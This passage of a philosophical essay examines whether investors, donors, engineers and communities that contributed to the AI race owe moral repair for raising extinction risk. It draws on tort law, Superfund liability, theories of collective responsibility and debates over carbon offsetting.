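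A second driving case, which Adams takes from the legal philosopher Tony Honoré, comes closer to a duty. A car hits a pedestrian who darts into the road, and the accident is entirely his fault. The driver must stop, call an ambulance and give what help she can. A bystander should help too, but Adams thinks the responsibility falls more clearly and more heavily on the driver. He says this is because she was responsible all along for protecting other people from her driving, and helping the pedestrian is the next part of that responsibility. The driver therefore has a stronger duty to act than other people do, even though she was not at fault, and Premise 3 needs a duty very like this one.

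Drivers, however, take on a role that society has defined in detail through licences, rules and compulsory insurance, and other people step into the road relying on them to drive properly. In 2021 no comparable rules existed for people who put money into AI companies. Adams thinks responsibility for outcomes matters morally mainly because people need to count on one another. A founder who tells the public that his company will put safety first has invited people to count on him, but it is less clear that Ruth did.

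Miller's example is a man who pours waste into a river with no reason to think it harmful. Years later, it turns out to have done lasting damage. Miller says he must clean it up or compensate the people it harmed, even though he could not have foreseen it. (This goes beyond outcome responsibility as Dzah reports it, which covers only what a reasonable person would have foreseen. The difference matters for a researcher who improved AI in 2010 without a thought of catastrophe, but not for Ruth, who foresaw the danger very well.)

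Miller mentions two exceptions to this. The polluter may be excused if the link between the waste and the damage is very indirect, or if the process that produced the waste also greatly benefited the wider community. Ruth can claim both. Her money increased the danger only through a company's decisions, its engineers' work and its rivals' reactions, and AI is already useful to a great many people. The appeal to benefits seems weak if the harm is the death of everyone who enjoyed them. The appeal to indirectness is serious, and it is stronger the smaller and more distant the contribution was.

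One reply is that other people's later choices excuse a contributor only if she couldn't predict them. Miller imagines ten travellers who foolishly hire a single camel to carry all their luggage across a desert. The first traveller's bags do no harm by themselves, and the camel collapses when the ninth person adds hers. The first traveller still shares the responsibility, because anyone could have predicted the collapse. Miller thinks early emitters of carbon were different, since they had no idea what later generations would do once they knew about the climate. People who joined the AI race while predicting that it would speed up were in the travellers' position, because they could see that others would add to what they had done.

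### Risks that are worth taking

Most of these cases involve one person and one victim. AI companies expose everybody to a risk while doing something that may be enormously useful. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, argues that a society's permitting such an activity doesn't settle whether those who impose the risk owe repair, though many people think it does.

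Endörfer gives the example of Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but loses an arm when debris falls from a passing aircraft. Ten million people live under flight paths without ever flying, and each has a one-in-a-million chance over a lifetime of suffering an injury like Jeb's, so about ten will. Suppose $500,000 would fully compensate for the injury. The beneficiaries of air travel could pay that amount to each person who is hurt, or they could pay all ten million people fifty cents in advance and nothing afterwards. Both schemes cost $5 million, but Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb after his injury that he has already had his fifty cents.

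The argument uses contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles for general behaviour that nobody could reasonably reject. Contractualists disagree about whether to judge a principle from people's standpoint before anyone is hurt or afterwards. Before the flight, Jeb has no complaint about the fifty cents, because it is worth exactly as much to him as a one-in-a-million chance of $500,000. Once the debris has hit him, he can reject any principle that leaves him without an arm and without the money. Endörfer concludes that the later standpoint is the right one. On that view, compensation is part of what makes flying permissible, so Jeb can have a claim on the airline even if it did nothing wrong.

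This is a good answer to anyone who thinks compensation must be a punishment, but it is harder to apply to catastrophe. Endörfer accepts that nobody can compensate the dead, and he thinks an activity almost certain to kill someone should normally be banned. He makes an exception if a ban would cause more deaths than it prevented, which is why ambulances may run red lights. People who say that slowing AI down will lead to deaths are in effect appealing to this exception.

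Even the ban is hard to apply, because it depends on whether a harm is foreseeable, and Endörfer's two tests for that can give different answers. The first is whether someone will almost certainly suffer the harm. The second is whether each person's chance of suffering it is at least about one divided by the number of people at risk. Aircraft debris passes both tests. With ten million people at risk independently, the chance that it injures at least one of them is over 99.99 percent. But an AI catastrophe would kill everyone together or no one. If its probability is one in ten, each person faces a risk 100,000 times as great as Jeb's, which easily passes the second test, but it fails the first because there is a 90 percent chance that nobody dies. Endörfer designed his account for accidents that happen to a few people at a time. It supports compensation for injuries and financial losses caused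 by AI much better than it supports a debt for the risk of extinction.

### Benefit and capacity

Honoré also thought it fair that people who stand to gain from an uncertain situation should bear its losses, if they have some control over it or chose to enter it. Adams agrees with the basic idea, and gives "Heads, I win; Tails, you lose" as the familiar model of an unfair bet. A founder's shares in an AI company are close to such a bet. He becomes a billionaire if AI goes well, but if it goes badly, he dies along with eight billion people who never had any shares.

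Benefit by itself is a much weaker ground for owing repair. Miller imagines that his grandfather stole a valuable picture from yours and that it still hangs in his hall. He should give it back, although he stole nothing himself. But if his grandfather took the picture to settle a debt of about the same value that yours had refused to pay, Miller may keep it. The duty to repair depends on the wrong behind the benefit. A retired teacher whose pension fund holds Google shares has gained from AI too, but it would be strange to tell her that she owes repair for the AI race. Iwaki reports that the philosopher Henry Shue thinks rich countries should pay for past environmental damage according to the *unfair* advantage they took.

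Benefit is still useful for working out how much a contributor owes. Iwaki points out that it is nearly impossible to separate one person's part in a large economic system from everyone else's, and he also has doubts about measuring what each person gained. But a shareholder's gain is easier to determine than her effect on AI progress. Nobody knows whether Ruth brought AI forward by two minutes or fourteen hours, but her broker can tell her that she has gained $49.8 million. If she owes something on another ground, that figure is a natural upper limit on the profit anyone could ask her to give up.

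A duty based on capacity, like the duty to save the child in Singer's pond, falls on anyone able to help, so Ruth and Daniel have it equally. Athol Williams, in *Ranking Agents of Justice*, says that writers on the duties of corporations usually use capacity alone to decide who should act, which he finds too simple. For past contributors, capacity mainly limits what they can do about a debt they have for some other reason. A contributor who has lost all his money can't fund research, but he can still give an honest account of what he did.

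### What Superfund makes polluters pay for

The United States has made companies pay for old pollution without proof of fault since 1980. Congress passed the Superfund law after residents of Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, discovered they were living on and around a chemical dump. The law covers the present owners and operators of a contaminated site, those who owned or ran it at the time of the dumping, businesses that arranged for their waste to go there, and hauliers who chose the site. If the government can't separate their shares, it may recover the whole cost from one of them.

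The law can also impose liability retroactively. In 1971 a small Missouri manufacturer, Northeastern Pharmaceutical, buried about 85 drums of chemical waste on a farm. Fifteen years later a federal appeals court held the company liable under Superfund, a law that did not exist when the drums were buried. The court also held the vice-president who had approved the plan personally liable.

Critics call this unfair because companies could not have obeyed a law that Congress had not yet passed, and charging them in 1986 could not have changed how carefully anyone handled waste in 1971. Some of the companies that paid had followed the normal practice of their day, and some paid for waste that other people had dumped. The usual reply is that the drums are still there and somebody has to pay to remove them. Taxpayers neither buried the drums nor saved money by burying them. The court thought it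 rational for Congress to charge those who had created the sites and profited from them. This shows that the manufacturer is a better candidate to pay than the taxpayer, though the charge still came as a surprise.

The objection has less force against a moral duty. It is mainly a complaint about the state taking people's money under a rule they could not have known. Nobody would force Ruth to pay, and the idea that people who endanger others should help deal with the danger was not new in 2021.

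Superfund is nevertheless a limited precedent for charging people like her. It does not make shareholders liable merely for owning shares. In 1998 the Supreme Court held that even a parent company is not liable just because it owns and controls the polluter. The parent must have run the polluting site itself or abused the corporate form. Lenders are also exempt if they stay out of the site's management. In 2009 the Court ruled that Shell was not liable for spills of pesticides it had sold to a distributor in California. Shell knew that some spilled on delivery, but it had meant to sell a useful product, not to dispose of waste. In the same case, the railways that owned part of the land had to pay only 9 percent of the cost.

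So the law holds people who ran a harmful operation liable much more readily than those who supplied money or tools. This is partly because few people would buy shares if they might have to pay for a company's worst mistake. A moral duty could reach further than the law does, but Superfund alone doesn't justify extending it to small investors.

### Four contributors

Conrad founded a frontier AI developer in 2019 because he thought someone careful should lead the field. His shares are worth $900 million. Lesley gave $3 million to a nonprofit AI laboratory in 2016 and got nothing when it later began to sell its models. Piotr trained large models at Conrad's company for eighteen months, became worried, and left before earning any shares. Amina, at a university, invented a way to get language models to follow instructions, hoping to make them easier to control. Conrad's company used it to build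 a chatbot that millions of people pay for. All four acted on beliefs that were reasonable at the time.

| | Fault | Outcome responsibility without fault | Benefit | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conrad, founder with equity | Only if he ignored later warnings | Yes, strong | Yes, very large | Very high |
| Lesley, donor who made no profit | No | Yes, but indirect | No | Depends on what she has left |
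| Piotr, engineer who left early | No | Yes, small | Only his pay | Low in money, some in skill |
| Amina, safety researcher | No | Doubtful | Some, to her career | Low in money, high in skill |

The case against Conrad is the strongest, and the good-faith objection barely weakens it. He set the pace, he asked the public to rely on his caution, and he keeps the gains if the gamble succeeds. Ruth benefits in the same way on a smaller scale, but she had hardly more control over the company than the retired teacher has over Google.

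Benefit can't be the only ground for owing repair, since Honoré's driver owes it without having profited from the accident. If it were, Ruth would owe a lot and Lesley nothing, even though Lesley's gift was fifteen times as large and may have done more to speed up AI. But Lesley has already given up $3 million for what she took to be the public good. She could reasonably complain if people responded by asking her for more, as the firefighter could if asked to pay for the door. And if other donors would have replaced her money, she may have made little difference.

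Piotr did more of the building than Lesley or Ruth. Leaving stopped his contribution from growing, but the company kept all the work he had already done. He could probably have earned about as much elsewhere, so the job gave him little he would not have had anyway. He seems to owe something, but little of it can be money.

Like Shell, Amina made something useful, and another company decided what to do with it. If she had no idea that anyone would sell it, the link between her work and the race is probably too indirect for her to owe repair. But a method that makes a model do what people ask also makes it worth paying for, and a researcher in her field might well have foreseen that. In that case she is like the first traveller with the camel, except that her work may have reduced the total harm. If the method's safety benefit outweighed the harm from the chatbot speeding up AI, she has nothing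 to repair, whatever she foresaw.

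## Whether a community can owe repair

Conrad, Lesley, Piotr and Amina might all have met at the same conference, since many real contributors moved in overlapping circles. Some were effective altruists, and some were rationalists, members of a loose, largely online community that discusses how to reason better and was early to take up the danger from AI. They gave one another advice, money and credibility. Individually, most of them owe little, because each did little, meant well, or could easily have been replaced. But together they may have changed the AI industry a good deal. If what they owe individually adds up to less than the harm, perhaps the community owes the rest.

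### Organisations, movements and mere sets

Whether a community can owe repair may depend on how it is organised. Collins (2019), in *The Tripartite Model*, sorts groups into three kinds. A collective has its own procedure for making decisions, and its members generally go along with the results. States and companies are collectives, and so are three friends at the beach who talk until they agree on lunch. A coalition has no such procedure, but its members openly share a goal and tend to work together towards it when they meet, as environmentalists do. Any other group is a combination. Bankers, for example, are a combination if each cares only about their own bank.

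Coefficient Giving and Anthropic are both collectives. Each can consider what it owes, vote on it and pay. If Coefficient Giving owes anything for the OpenAI grant, it still owes it after changing its name, and would still owe it if everyone who worked on the grant left. Effective altruism as a whole is closer to a coalition, though it contains many collectives. The people who have made money on AI shares are a combination, which includes both Ruth and hedge-fund managers who have never worried about AI.

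A collective may owe repair even if nobody in it did anything wrong. Dzah gives the example of an Air New Zealand flight that hit Mount Erebus in Antarctica in 1979, killing all 257 people on board. Poor organisation at the company produced a faulty flight plan, but no single employee could reasonably have foreseen the disaster. Similarly, a foundation might fund a dangerous project because one team checked the budget, another checked the founders' characters, and nobody had the job of asking whether the grant would speed up a race.

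### Whether a group that cannot decide can owe

Collins argues that only collectives, meaning groups that can make decisions as a group, have duties of their own. A duty is something to take into account when deciding what to do, and a group with no way of deciding cannot take anything into account. No one could decide on behalf of effective altruism to pay a bill for $100 million. Blame is a judgement people make about what has already happened, so the argument leaves open whether a movement could deserve blame for something it has no duty to repair.

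Collins thinks that people who say a movement has a duty should mean that each member has a duty to coordinate with the others. In her view, members of a coalition should assume that the others will do their parts in a joint plan, and then do their own, but members of a combination have to reason as separate individuals. Jaan Tallinn was reasoning as a separate individual when he judged that Anthropic would have found the money without him. A member of a coalition would have asked what people worried about AI should do about Anthropic together. That question makes sense only if she can count on the others, so Wei Dai's doubt about linked decisions applies here too.

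Other philosophers think Collins asks for too much organisation. Björnsson (2020), in *Group Duties Without Decision-Making Procedures*, disputes her defence of requiring a decision-making procedure. Bölek, in *How Social Movements Bear Collective Duties*, agrees with Bill Wringe that a movement can have a duty without one. Wringe thinks it is enough for the members to share a sense that they have the duty together, while Bölek bases the duty on moral certainties so basic that people can unite around them. Both accounts suit a civil rights movement better than effective altruism, whose members share neither a feeling nor a certainty that they owe repair for AI. Wringe's account also seems to let a movement escape a debt if its members never feel that they owe it.

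In 1970, Virginia Held defended collective responsibility on different grounds. *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections* (Schmid, 2016) discusses a version of her best-known case, in which a bully is beating someone up in a subway car. He is stronger than any one passenger, but two of them together could stop him, and nobody intervenes. Held thinks we would hold the passengers responsible for failing to act as a group, although they are strangers with no procedure for deciding anything. She says that in some cases each of them is responsible for not turning the collection into an organised group, even if none is responsible for failing to do what such a group should have done.

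Schmid adds a passenger who does everything right. She calls the police, looks for a partner and asks aloud for help, but the others avoid her eye. It would be wrong to blame her, but she is still part of the group that failed, because the others should have acted with her. Schmid concludes that the group as a whole failed, but the blame falls on those who refused.

The people who feared AI in 2021 were much better placed to organise than strangers on a train, since they already had forums, conferences and foundations. But they lacked the passengers' certainty about what to do. Everyone in the train car can see that somebody should stop the bully, whereas many conscientious people thought that backing Anthropic would make the world safer. Held says we can hold someone responsible for an act only if he is aware of its nature. Her argument therefore only weakly supports blaming the movement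 for what it did in 2021. It better supports a duty to organise now, for those who have come to believe that they helped create the danger. Collins would also accept that duty, as one that each person has.

### Sharing aims, sharing benefits

David Miller's theory of collective responsibility includes more people. Steinhoff (2014), in *A Critique of David Miller's Like Minded Group and Cooperative Practice Models*, quotes Miller's two main examples. In one, a mob rampages through a neighbourhood. Some people smash windows, some shout threats, and others run alongside urging them on. Miller holds the whole mob responsible, and he starts from equal shares of responsibility because it may be impossible to work out how much each person did.

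In the other example, a firm's employees control it and vote to keep dumping chemicals in a river because a cleaner process would cost more. Miller thinks the minority who voted against dumping must still pay their share of the clean-up, because they draw their wages from the firm and had a fair chance to change its policy. They don't necessarily deserve blame, though.

Steinhoff rejects both models, because he thinks that people are responsible only for what they do themselves. If the police can't tell which of two identical twins committed a murder, they may not punish both, and he thinks Miller makes the same mistake as punishing both when he assigns equal shares to the members of the mob. Against the other model, he describes a man named Wong, who belongs to a club that meets on Sundays and votes on what to do. After sport they usually go to a bar, where a member called Lee often starts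 a fight. Steinhoff thinks Wong owes Lee's victims nothing, although he enjoys the club and has an equal vote, because he has no part in the fights and has repeatedly voted to expel Lee.

The twins example is a good objection to dividing responsibility equally among the mob, but a poor objection to holding the firm's employees responsible. Wong gains nothing from Lee's fights and would enjoy his Sundays more without them, whereas the employees earn higher wages because the firm saves money by polluting. A dissenter who keeps part of the proceeds has something to give back, but this supports asking her for at most what she gained, which is less than Miller wants.

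Miller's models also fit small groups better than large ones. Ulaş (2011), in *Miller's models and their applicability to nations*, argues that as a group grows, the outlook its members share becomes too vague to have caused anything. Effective altruists share the aim of doing as much good as they can. Some took that as a reason to back AI companies and others as a reason to buy bednets, so the shared aim explains very little about why anyone invested in Anthropic.

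### Dividing a debt of $100 million

Even when an organised group clearly owes money, paying it leaves the members with less. Collins, in *Distributing States' Duties*, begins with five teenagers who do odd jobs together. While they are carrying a bookcase downstairs, Tim chats instead of watching his feet, stumbles, and lets it fall on a child's foot. Dawn had worn sturdy shoes and craned her neck to see each step. Collins thinks that if the group owes the medical bill purely because of the wrong, Tim should pay all of it. Splitting it equally would be unfair to Dawn and would give Tim less reason to be careful next time.

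Under Collins's general proposal, a group first divides the cost of its duty among the grounds of that duty, according to how much each ground counts. It then divides each portion among its members, according to how strongly that ground applies to them. She designed this for states and other organised groups, so it applies to a movement only by extension.

Suppose that a society of donors voted in 2019 to back a frontier developer and now owes $100 million in repair. A member foundation gave the developer a grant, and ten other members bought shares in it. A thousand people joined the society later. The debt is divided among the members 50 percent by contribution, 30 percent by benefit and 20 percent by ability to pay. The foundation made 60 percent of the contribution, and the ten investors made the rest in equal parts. Only the investors profited. The foundation has 50 percent of the members'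 combined ability to pay, the investors together have 40 percent, and the newcomers together have 10 percent.

| | Contribution | Benefit | Capacity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The foundation | $30 million | $0 | $10 million | $40 million |
| Each of ten investors | $2 million | $3 million | $800,000 | $5.8 million |
| Each of 1,000 later members | $0 | $0 | $2,000 | $2,000 |

Now suppose the foundation has spent all its money and closed. If the investors pay only for their own contribution, they cover $20 million of the $50 million assigned to contribution. Collins would then ask whether the remaining grounds, benefit and capacity, are strong enough to support the rest of the debt. If they are, the society divides the outstanding $80 million between them in their original ratio of 30 to 20, which is 60% to 40%. Benefit accounts for $48 million, all from the investors. Capacity accounts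 for $32 million, which the investors and the newcomers share four to one. Each investor now pays $9.36 million and each newcomer pays $6,400.

The newcomers' bill has more than tripled because somebody else ran out of money, so Collins adds a limit. A member may not be charged more on any ground than that ground could justify by itself. If a newcomer's ability to help justifies a charge of at most $3,000, the thousand newcomers pay $3 million, and the other $3.4 million goes unpaid unless the investors' profits can justify charging the investors more.

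Collins admits that nobody can weigh these grounds precisely, but the newcomers' share is small on any weighting. Together they would pay $10 million even if the original debt rested entirely on capacity, and nothing if it rested entirely on contribution.

### Newcomers, dissenters and malaria workers

Priya joined the society in 2024. In the table, she owes $2,000 for capacity, but Daniel has never joined and could write the same cheque, so capacity gives her no more reason to pay than he has. Collins faces a similar problem with states. Suppose the people who persecuted Myanmar's Rohingya minority die, but the country's relationship with the Rohingya is still badly damaged. Australia might be best able to help the Rohingya, but only Myanmar can do much to repair that relationship. Similarly, Priya can do things Daniel can't, such as vote at the society's meetings, question its leaders,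 and press it to stop recommending jobs at frontier developers. These abilities give her a special duty, though mostly one of effort rather than money. If the society's AI profits pay her salary, she has also benefited, and could owe more for that reason.

Tom was a member in 2019 and argued against backing the developer. He is in Dawn's position, and he resembles the Americans who protested against the invasion of Iraq. Collins says they could fairly ask why they should pay to help Iraqis whose lives the invasion ruined. They should pay only for whatever part of the duty rests on being able to help rather than on the wrong done. So Tom owes nothing for the decision itself, but if he later bought the developer's shares, he owes as much for his profit as any other investor who made the same amount.

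Miller would not excuse Tom merely for speaking up, because he thinks people who lose a fair vote must normally accept the burdens it creates. He makes an exception for decisions so offensive that they would justify civil disobedience. If the decision risked everyone's life, as Tom believed, the exception may cover him. Steinhoff finds this exception very odd, since it excuses people who opposed a terrible decision but not people who opposed a slightly bad one in exactly the same way.

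Grace has never had anything to do with AI. She works for a malaria charity that effective altruists support. One could argue that charities like hers helped AI companies recruit by making effective altruism respectable. Steinhoff discusses a similar argument about a civil rights protester whose marches foreseeably provoke the Ku Klux Klan, which then murders someone. The protester contributed to the climate in which the murder happened but does not owe compensation for it. Grace's link to the AI race is weaker still, and charging her charity would take money from people who had no part in that race. A foundation that funds both malaria work and AI is in a different position, because it owes the debt itself and must find the money somewhere in its budget.

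### What members have said

Some of the sharpest criticism has come from insiders. The journalist Dylan Matthews, who attended an effective altruism conference in 2015, has since lamented getting AI so wrong. henryaj, who joined the movement in about 2013, asks instead whether being right so early did more harm. William Saunders sometimes imagined, while working at OpenAI, that he was a nuclear physicist in the 1940s. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he writes that many of the kind of people drawn to effective altruism would have joined those physicists, and calls them "naive but clever technologists". His remark describes a type of person, so it is closer to Miller's like-minded group than to any decision the movement made.

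Defenders of the community point to its members' achievements. In the discussion of *the ai people have been right a lot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant granted that speeding up AI might outweigh the community's good work, but thought it hard to deny that there had been progress in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. If the movement has to answer for its members' mistakes, it seems fair to credit it with their successes too. Whether it owes a debt, and how large, would then depend on the same disputed estimates as Ruth's. Members also disagreed from early on about how openly to warn people about AI, which makes it harder to hold them all responsible for one policy.

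Staff of rival companies have shown that they can act together. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir 2026) records that 1,134 people had signed a public statement of that name by 28 July 2026, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Like Held's passengers, they had no common employer or procedure for making decisions. Their signatures make it harder for any of them to say that nobody else would have joined in, though signing is not an admission of debt. In *Beyond individualism*, Collins (2019) argues that people have a duty to signal their willingness to coordinate when they could do more good together than separately. The 867 who gave their names did this more fully than the 267 who signed anonymously, because a colleague looking for a partner can see whom to approach.

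## Whether reducing a risk can repair having raised it

Repair usually follows damage, as when someone breaks a window and mends it, or injures a person and pays the hospital bill. But the catastrophe that Ruth fears has not happened, so there is no damage to repair yet and nobody to compensate. If it does happen and kills everyone, Ruth and anyone she might have compensated will be dead. It is hard to see at first how a grant to AI safety researchers this year could repair anything.

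### Removing a danger, paying for exposure and paying for harm

Suppose a farmer digs a well near a village playground and leaves it open. He has a duty to cover it from the day he digs it. Perhaps he should also give the parents something for the weeks when their children were in danger. If a child falls in, he should pay for the injuries. These are separate duties, and only the last depends on an accident.

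American law recognises a duty like this. Under section 39 of the *Restatement Third of Torts*, an influential summary of the law on accidents and injuries, people whose earlier conduct has created a continuing risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to prevent or reduce the harm. The duty applies even if the conduct was "not tortious", according to the section as quoted on Jotwell, a website where law professors review recent scholarship. This means people have the duty even if no court would have made them pay damages for what they did.

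If a tyre bursts on a well-maintained lorry and its load of steel pipes rolls across a dark road, the driver must put out lights or call someone to clear the road, even though he has done nothing wrong and nobody is hurt. A stranger who drives past normally has no legal duty to do anything. Tony Honoré's driver, who had to help the pedestrian she hit, had a similar special duty, but the lorry driver's begins with the danger rather than with an injury.

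Cardi, Jenne and Villarreal, in *The Paradox of Continuing Risk*, find that 31 American jurisdictions have adopted the rule, meaning that at least one court there has applied it and none has rejected it. But courts often fail to apply or even mention it in cases where it seems relevant. Its wide acceptance is some evidence that the principle is sound, but judges have done little to work out how far it reaches. The rule covers people who merely contributed to creating a risk, though a small shareholder like Ruth would be very different from the usual defendant.

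The rule also helps with the driver whose brakes fail on an empty street. If she rolls to a stop without hitting anyone, the danger is over and she only has to fix the brakes. Ruth's situation would be the same if everyone already knew that advanced AI was safe. As things stand, she is more like a driver whose car is still rolling towards a town and who has to act before it gets there.

Paying people for having exposed them to a risk is much less promising. Byrne, in *Increasing the Risk That Someone Will Die Without Increasing the Risk*, thinks nobody owes compensation for a risk that comes to nothing, and asks what it could be compensation for. Endörfer's fifty cents for living under a flight path is one possible answer. But if Ruth gave one cent to each of the eight billion people she may have endangered, she would spend $80 million, more than her shares are worth, without reducing the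 danger. Most of them would surely prefer her to spend the money on reducing it.

Compensation for actual harm still matters for smaller disasters. If an AI system shut down a hospital's computers and patients died, their families could claim money from whoever was responsible. After an extinction, nobody would be left to compensate, so the only repair available for that risk is to remove the danger in advance.

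### Broome's duty of justice and Stefánsson's malaria charity

Ruth can't take back her investment the way the lorry driver can pick up his pipes. The company spent her $200,000 long ago, and if she sells her shares, someone else will own them. She can only pay for work that reduces the total danger. This is a form of offsetting, which means pairing an act that raises a risk or harm with one that lowers it by a matching amount. Philosophers have mostly discussed offsetting for greenhouse gases. They weren't writing about AI, so applying their arguments to Ruth is an inference, and its strength depends on how alike the two kinds of risk are.

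In *Climate Matters* (2012), John Broome distinguishes duties of justice from duties of goodness. We owe duties of justice to particular people, who have a right that we fulfil them. Duties of goodness are general duties to make the world better. Broome thinks that people who emit greenhouse gases for their own pleasure do an injustice to those whom the gases harm. But he argues that people who offset everything they emit leave no more gas in the atmosphere than if they had never lived, and so do no harm and no injustice. He also argues that they should not send the money to a more effective charity instead, because morality does not normally permit people to act unjustly in order to do more good.

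The argument about Ruth is similar. If her investment put people in danger, and AI safety research can cancel that danger, then justice gives her a reason to fund the research. Daniel has only the reason everyone has, which is that the research does good. Ruth's reason might hold even if funding bednets would do more good.

Stefánsson disagrees with Broome in *Should I offset or should I do more good?*, and begins with how little offsetting achieves. An average American emits around 1,200 tonnes of greenhouse gas in a lifetime. Offsetting all of it costs $6,000 at $5 a tonne, one of the lowest prices available. Stefánsson uses an estimate from Broome that this much gas shortens human lives by six months to seven years in total, adding up tiny effects on billions of people. So $6,000 spent on offsets saves at most seven years of life. In 2021 the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that the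 Malaria Consortium could save a life for $3,000 to $5,000, so $6,000 would save one or two people. Most would be small children, and each person saved would gain more than 57 years on average, eight times the most that offsetting could save.

Broome could accept all these figures, since he concedes that offsetting is an inefficient way to do good. Stefánsson's main argument is that offsetting also fails as a matter of justice, because the people it helps are not the people the emissions harmed. Weather is chaotic, so a small change in the air today can alter where and when storms form years later. If you go for a Sunday drive and then pay to plant trees, the drive might cause a flood that ruins one person's house, and the trees might prevent a drought that would have ruined someone else's farm. You owed it to the homeowner not to harm her, and saving a stranger's farm does nothing for her.

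He allows for rare exceptions. If your neighbour is about to drive the same route in a similar car, and you pay him to stay at home while you go, you may prevent the very harm you would have caused. But he thinks that normally the only substantial reason to offset is that it does some good, and a malaria charity does more good.

Stefánsson also considers the popular idea that if you break something, you should fix it. If I break Abel's window, I can't make up for it by mending Beatrice's bicycle, or even Abel's car unless he asks me to. Stefánsson thinks this is because the window belongs to Abel and I owe the repair to him. The atmosphere doesn't belong to anyone like that and can't be wronged, so restoring it doesn't make up for the emissions unless it helps the people they hurt. Someone could similarly object that "the AI situation" is not a victim, so Ruth repairs nothing by improving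 it unless that helps people she endangered.

### Who is in danger, and who ends up hurt

Barry and Cullity, in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, reply that Stefánsson has confused changing who gets hurt with making someone's prospects worse. In their example, a bag holds one numbered ball for each of a hundred people, and the person whose ball is drawn will be harmed. If you shake the bag just before the draw, there is a 99 percent chance that you change who is harmed, but everyone's risk is still one in a hundred, so you have not made anyone's prospects worse.

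They make the same point with an example about a river. Meg's motorboat discharges a toxin that could harm people downstream, but she also runs a machine that extracts as much toxin as the boat puts in. Peg rows a boat on the same river. Both boats stir the water and may change who swallows the toxin already there, but neither makes anyone more likely to be poisoned. Greg also takes a motorboat out on this river, but he runs his extractor in a different one. He makes people on the first river less safe and people on the second safer, and it isn't clear how he could justify this to the people on the first.

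Stefánsson thinks people who offset their emissions are like Greg. Barry and Cullity think they can be like Meg, provided they buy enough of the right offsets at the right times. The disagreement depends partly on what counts as risk. Barry and Cullity measure risk by the probabilities a reasonable person should assign on the available evidence. If someone fires a gun recklessly into a crowd, it is no defence that a perfectly informed physicist could have predicted a miss. On the evidence available, nobody can identify one group that the emissions endanger and another that the trees protect.

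Stefánsson and Willners answered with a lottery that has two bags. A person whose ball comes out of one bag is harmed, and a person whose ball comes out of the other benefits. Drawing from both leaves the average unchanged, but almost certainly hurts one person and helps another. They think there is a strong moral reason not to draw. Barry and Cullity reply in *Another Shake of the Bag* (2023) that this misses the point of their example, because an act may change who is harmed without worsening anybody's prospects.

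Elson (2024), in *Carbon Offsets and Shifting Harms*, accepts the two bags as a fair picture of offsetting but sees no injustice in drawing from both. Everyone's name is in each bag and nobody's risk has gone up, so he thinks everyone could reasonably agree to it. He also denies that there is a natural distribution of storms for offsetters to disturb. Suppose his students are playing musical chairs when he learns that an air-conditioning unit above one of the chairs will explode, but doesn't know which one. Whether he stops the music now or in thirty seconds affects who gets hurt, but no student has a right to have it stopped at either time. Elson adds that if moving harm around were unjust, buying a bicycle to replace a car would be unjust too, since making the bicycle also releases gases that change the weather. According to Elson, Broome has given up his earlier defence of offsetting and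 now holds a view much like Elson's.

The musical chairs example works because the explosion is coming anyway. Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Carbon Offsets and Concerns About Shifting Harms*, argues that emissions have a sensible default, which is not to emit. Someone who stays at home may allow harm that other people cause, but someone who flies and offsets does harm, and many philosophers think doing harm is worse than allowing it. He also thinks that being unable to identify the victims is a poor excuse. If anything, it adds another injustice, because nobody can ever compensate them.

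Most of this dispute doesn't arise when the risk is extinction. In that case the bag contains only white and black balls, and if a black ball is drawn, everybody dies. If Ruth puts in a black ball and then takes one out before the draw, every person alive has the same prospects as before. Unlike in the case of Greg's two rivers, no group is left at greater risk while another is made safer. It doesn't matter which black ball she takes out, since any of them would have killed the same people. Stefánsson's objection depends on a difference between the people harmed and the people helped, and here they are almost the same people. So if safety research does lower the total risk, Ruth can use it to make repair to the people she owes it to, while bednets protect only some of them, and from something else.

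His objection still holds for narrower harms. If Ruth's company built a chatbot that drove some users to despair, a grant to prevent human extinction would do very little for those users. AI could also put a translator out of work or help a thief empty a pensioner's bank account. If Ruth owes such people anything, she owes them ordinary compensation.

Timing also limits the comparison with the bag. Trees absorb carbon slowly, so emissions add to the danger before planting reduces it. Elson concedes that this could be unjust to people who live in the meantime. Barry and Cullity think the effect is usually too small to matter. Broome's estimate of six months of lost life assumes that the gas stays in the air for about a thousand years. If offsetting lags emission by an average of one year, the expected loss is about a thousandth of those six months, or roughly four hours. Barry and Cullity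 calculate that fifty years of driving in the United States takes an average of about eighty hours of life from pedestrians under twenty. AI leaves less room for delay, because nobody knows when the draw will be. If Ruth waits until she retires to take out her ball, she may be too late.

Offsetting may be worth doing even if it is imperfect. Maheshwari (2022), in *Why I Should Still Offset Rather Than Do More Good*, argues that when offsetting prevents some of the risks we impose on others, we fulfil some of the duties we owe them, and that this gives us a stronger reason to offset than to give to a more effective charity. Her argument suits Ruth's case, since nobody can show that a grant exactly matches sixteen minutes of acceleration. Someone who can't fully repair what they did should still repair part of it. But it doesn't follow that partial repair is more important than saving a child.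 That depends on how strict the duty to repair is, which "Why repair might bind more strictly than aid" considers.

Barry and Cullity give one reason to think that the child does not automatically take priority. Someone who does something risky for fun can pay to remove the risk or give the same money to a better charity. Barry and Cullity doubt that the better charity justifies leaving the risk in place. A factory owner could not excuse poisoning a river by saying that the filter would have cost as much as a hundred thousand bednets. But they also point out that he could do something less harmful and give the savings to charity, so his duty to pay for the filter does not show that he should have built the factory.

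### Taking back your own risk and reducing other people's

So far we have assumed that Ruth can take out a black ball. In practice, most of the balls belong to other people. Barry and Cullity (2021) introduced a distinction between two kinds of offsetting, sequestering and forestalling. Sequestering removes what the offsetter has released, or an equal amount of the same thing, as when someone plants trees to absorb carbon dioxide. Forestalling prevents other people from releasing it, as when someone supplies poor households with cleaner stoves. They think that sequestering can cancel a risk and that forestalling usually can't.

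Berkey's *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?* sets out the cases behind this view. A boater releases 100 units of toxin, enough to cause one extra cancer death on average, and extracts 100 units. He leaves the people downstream no worse off than if he had stayed at home. But if they had already paid him to extract those 100 units, the work can't also make up for his trip, because he owed it to them anyway.

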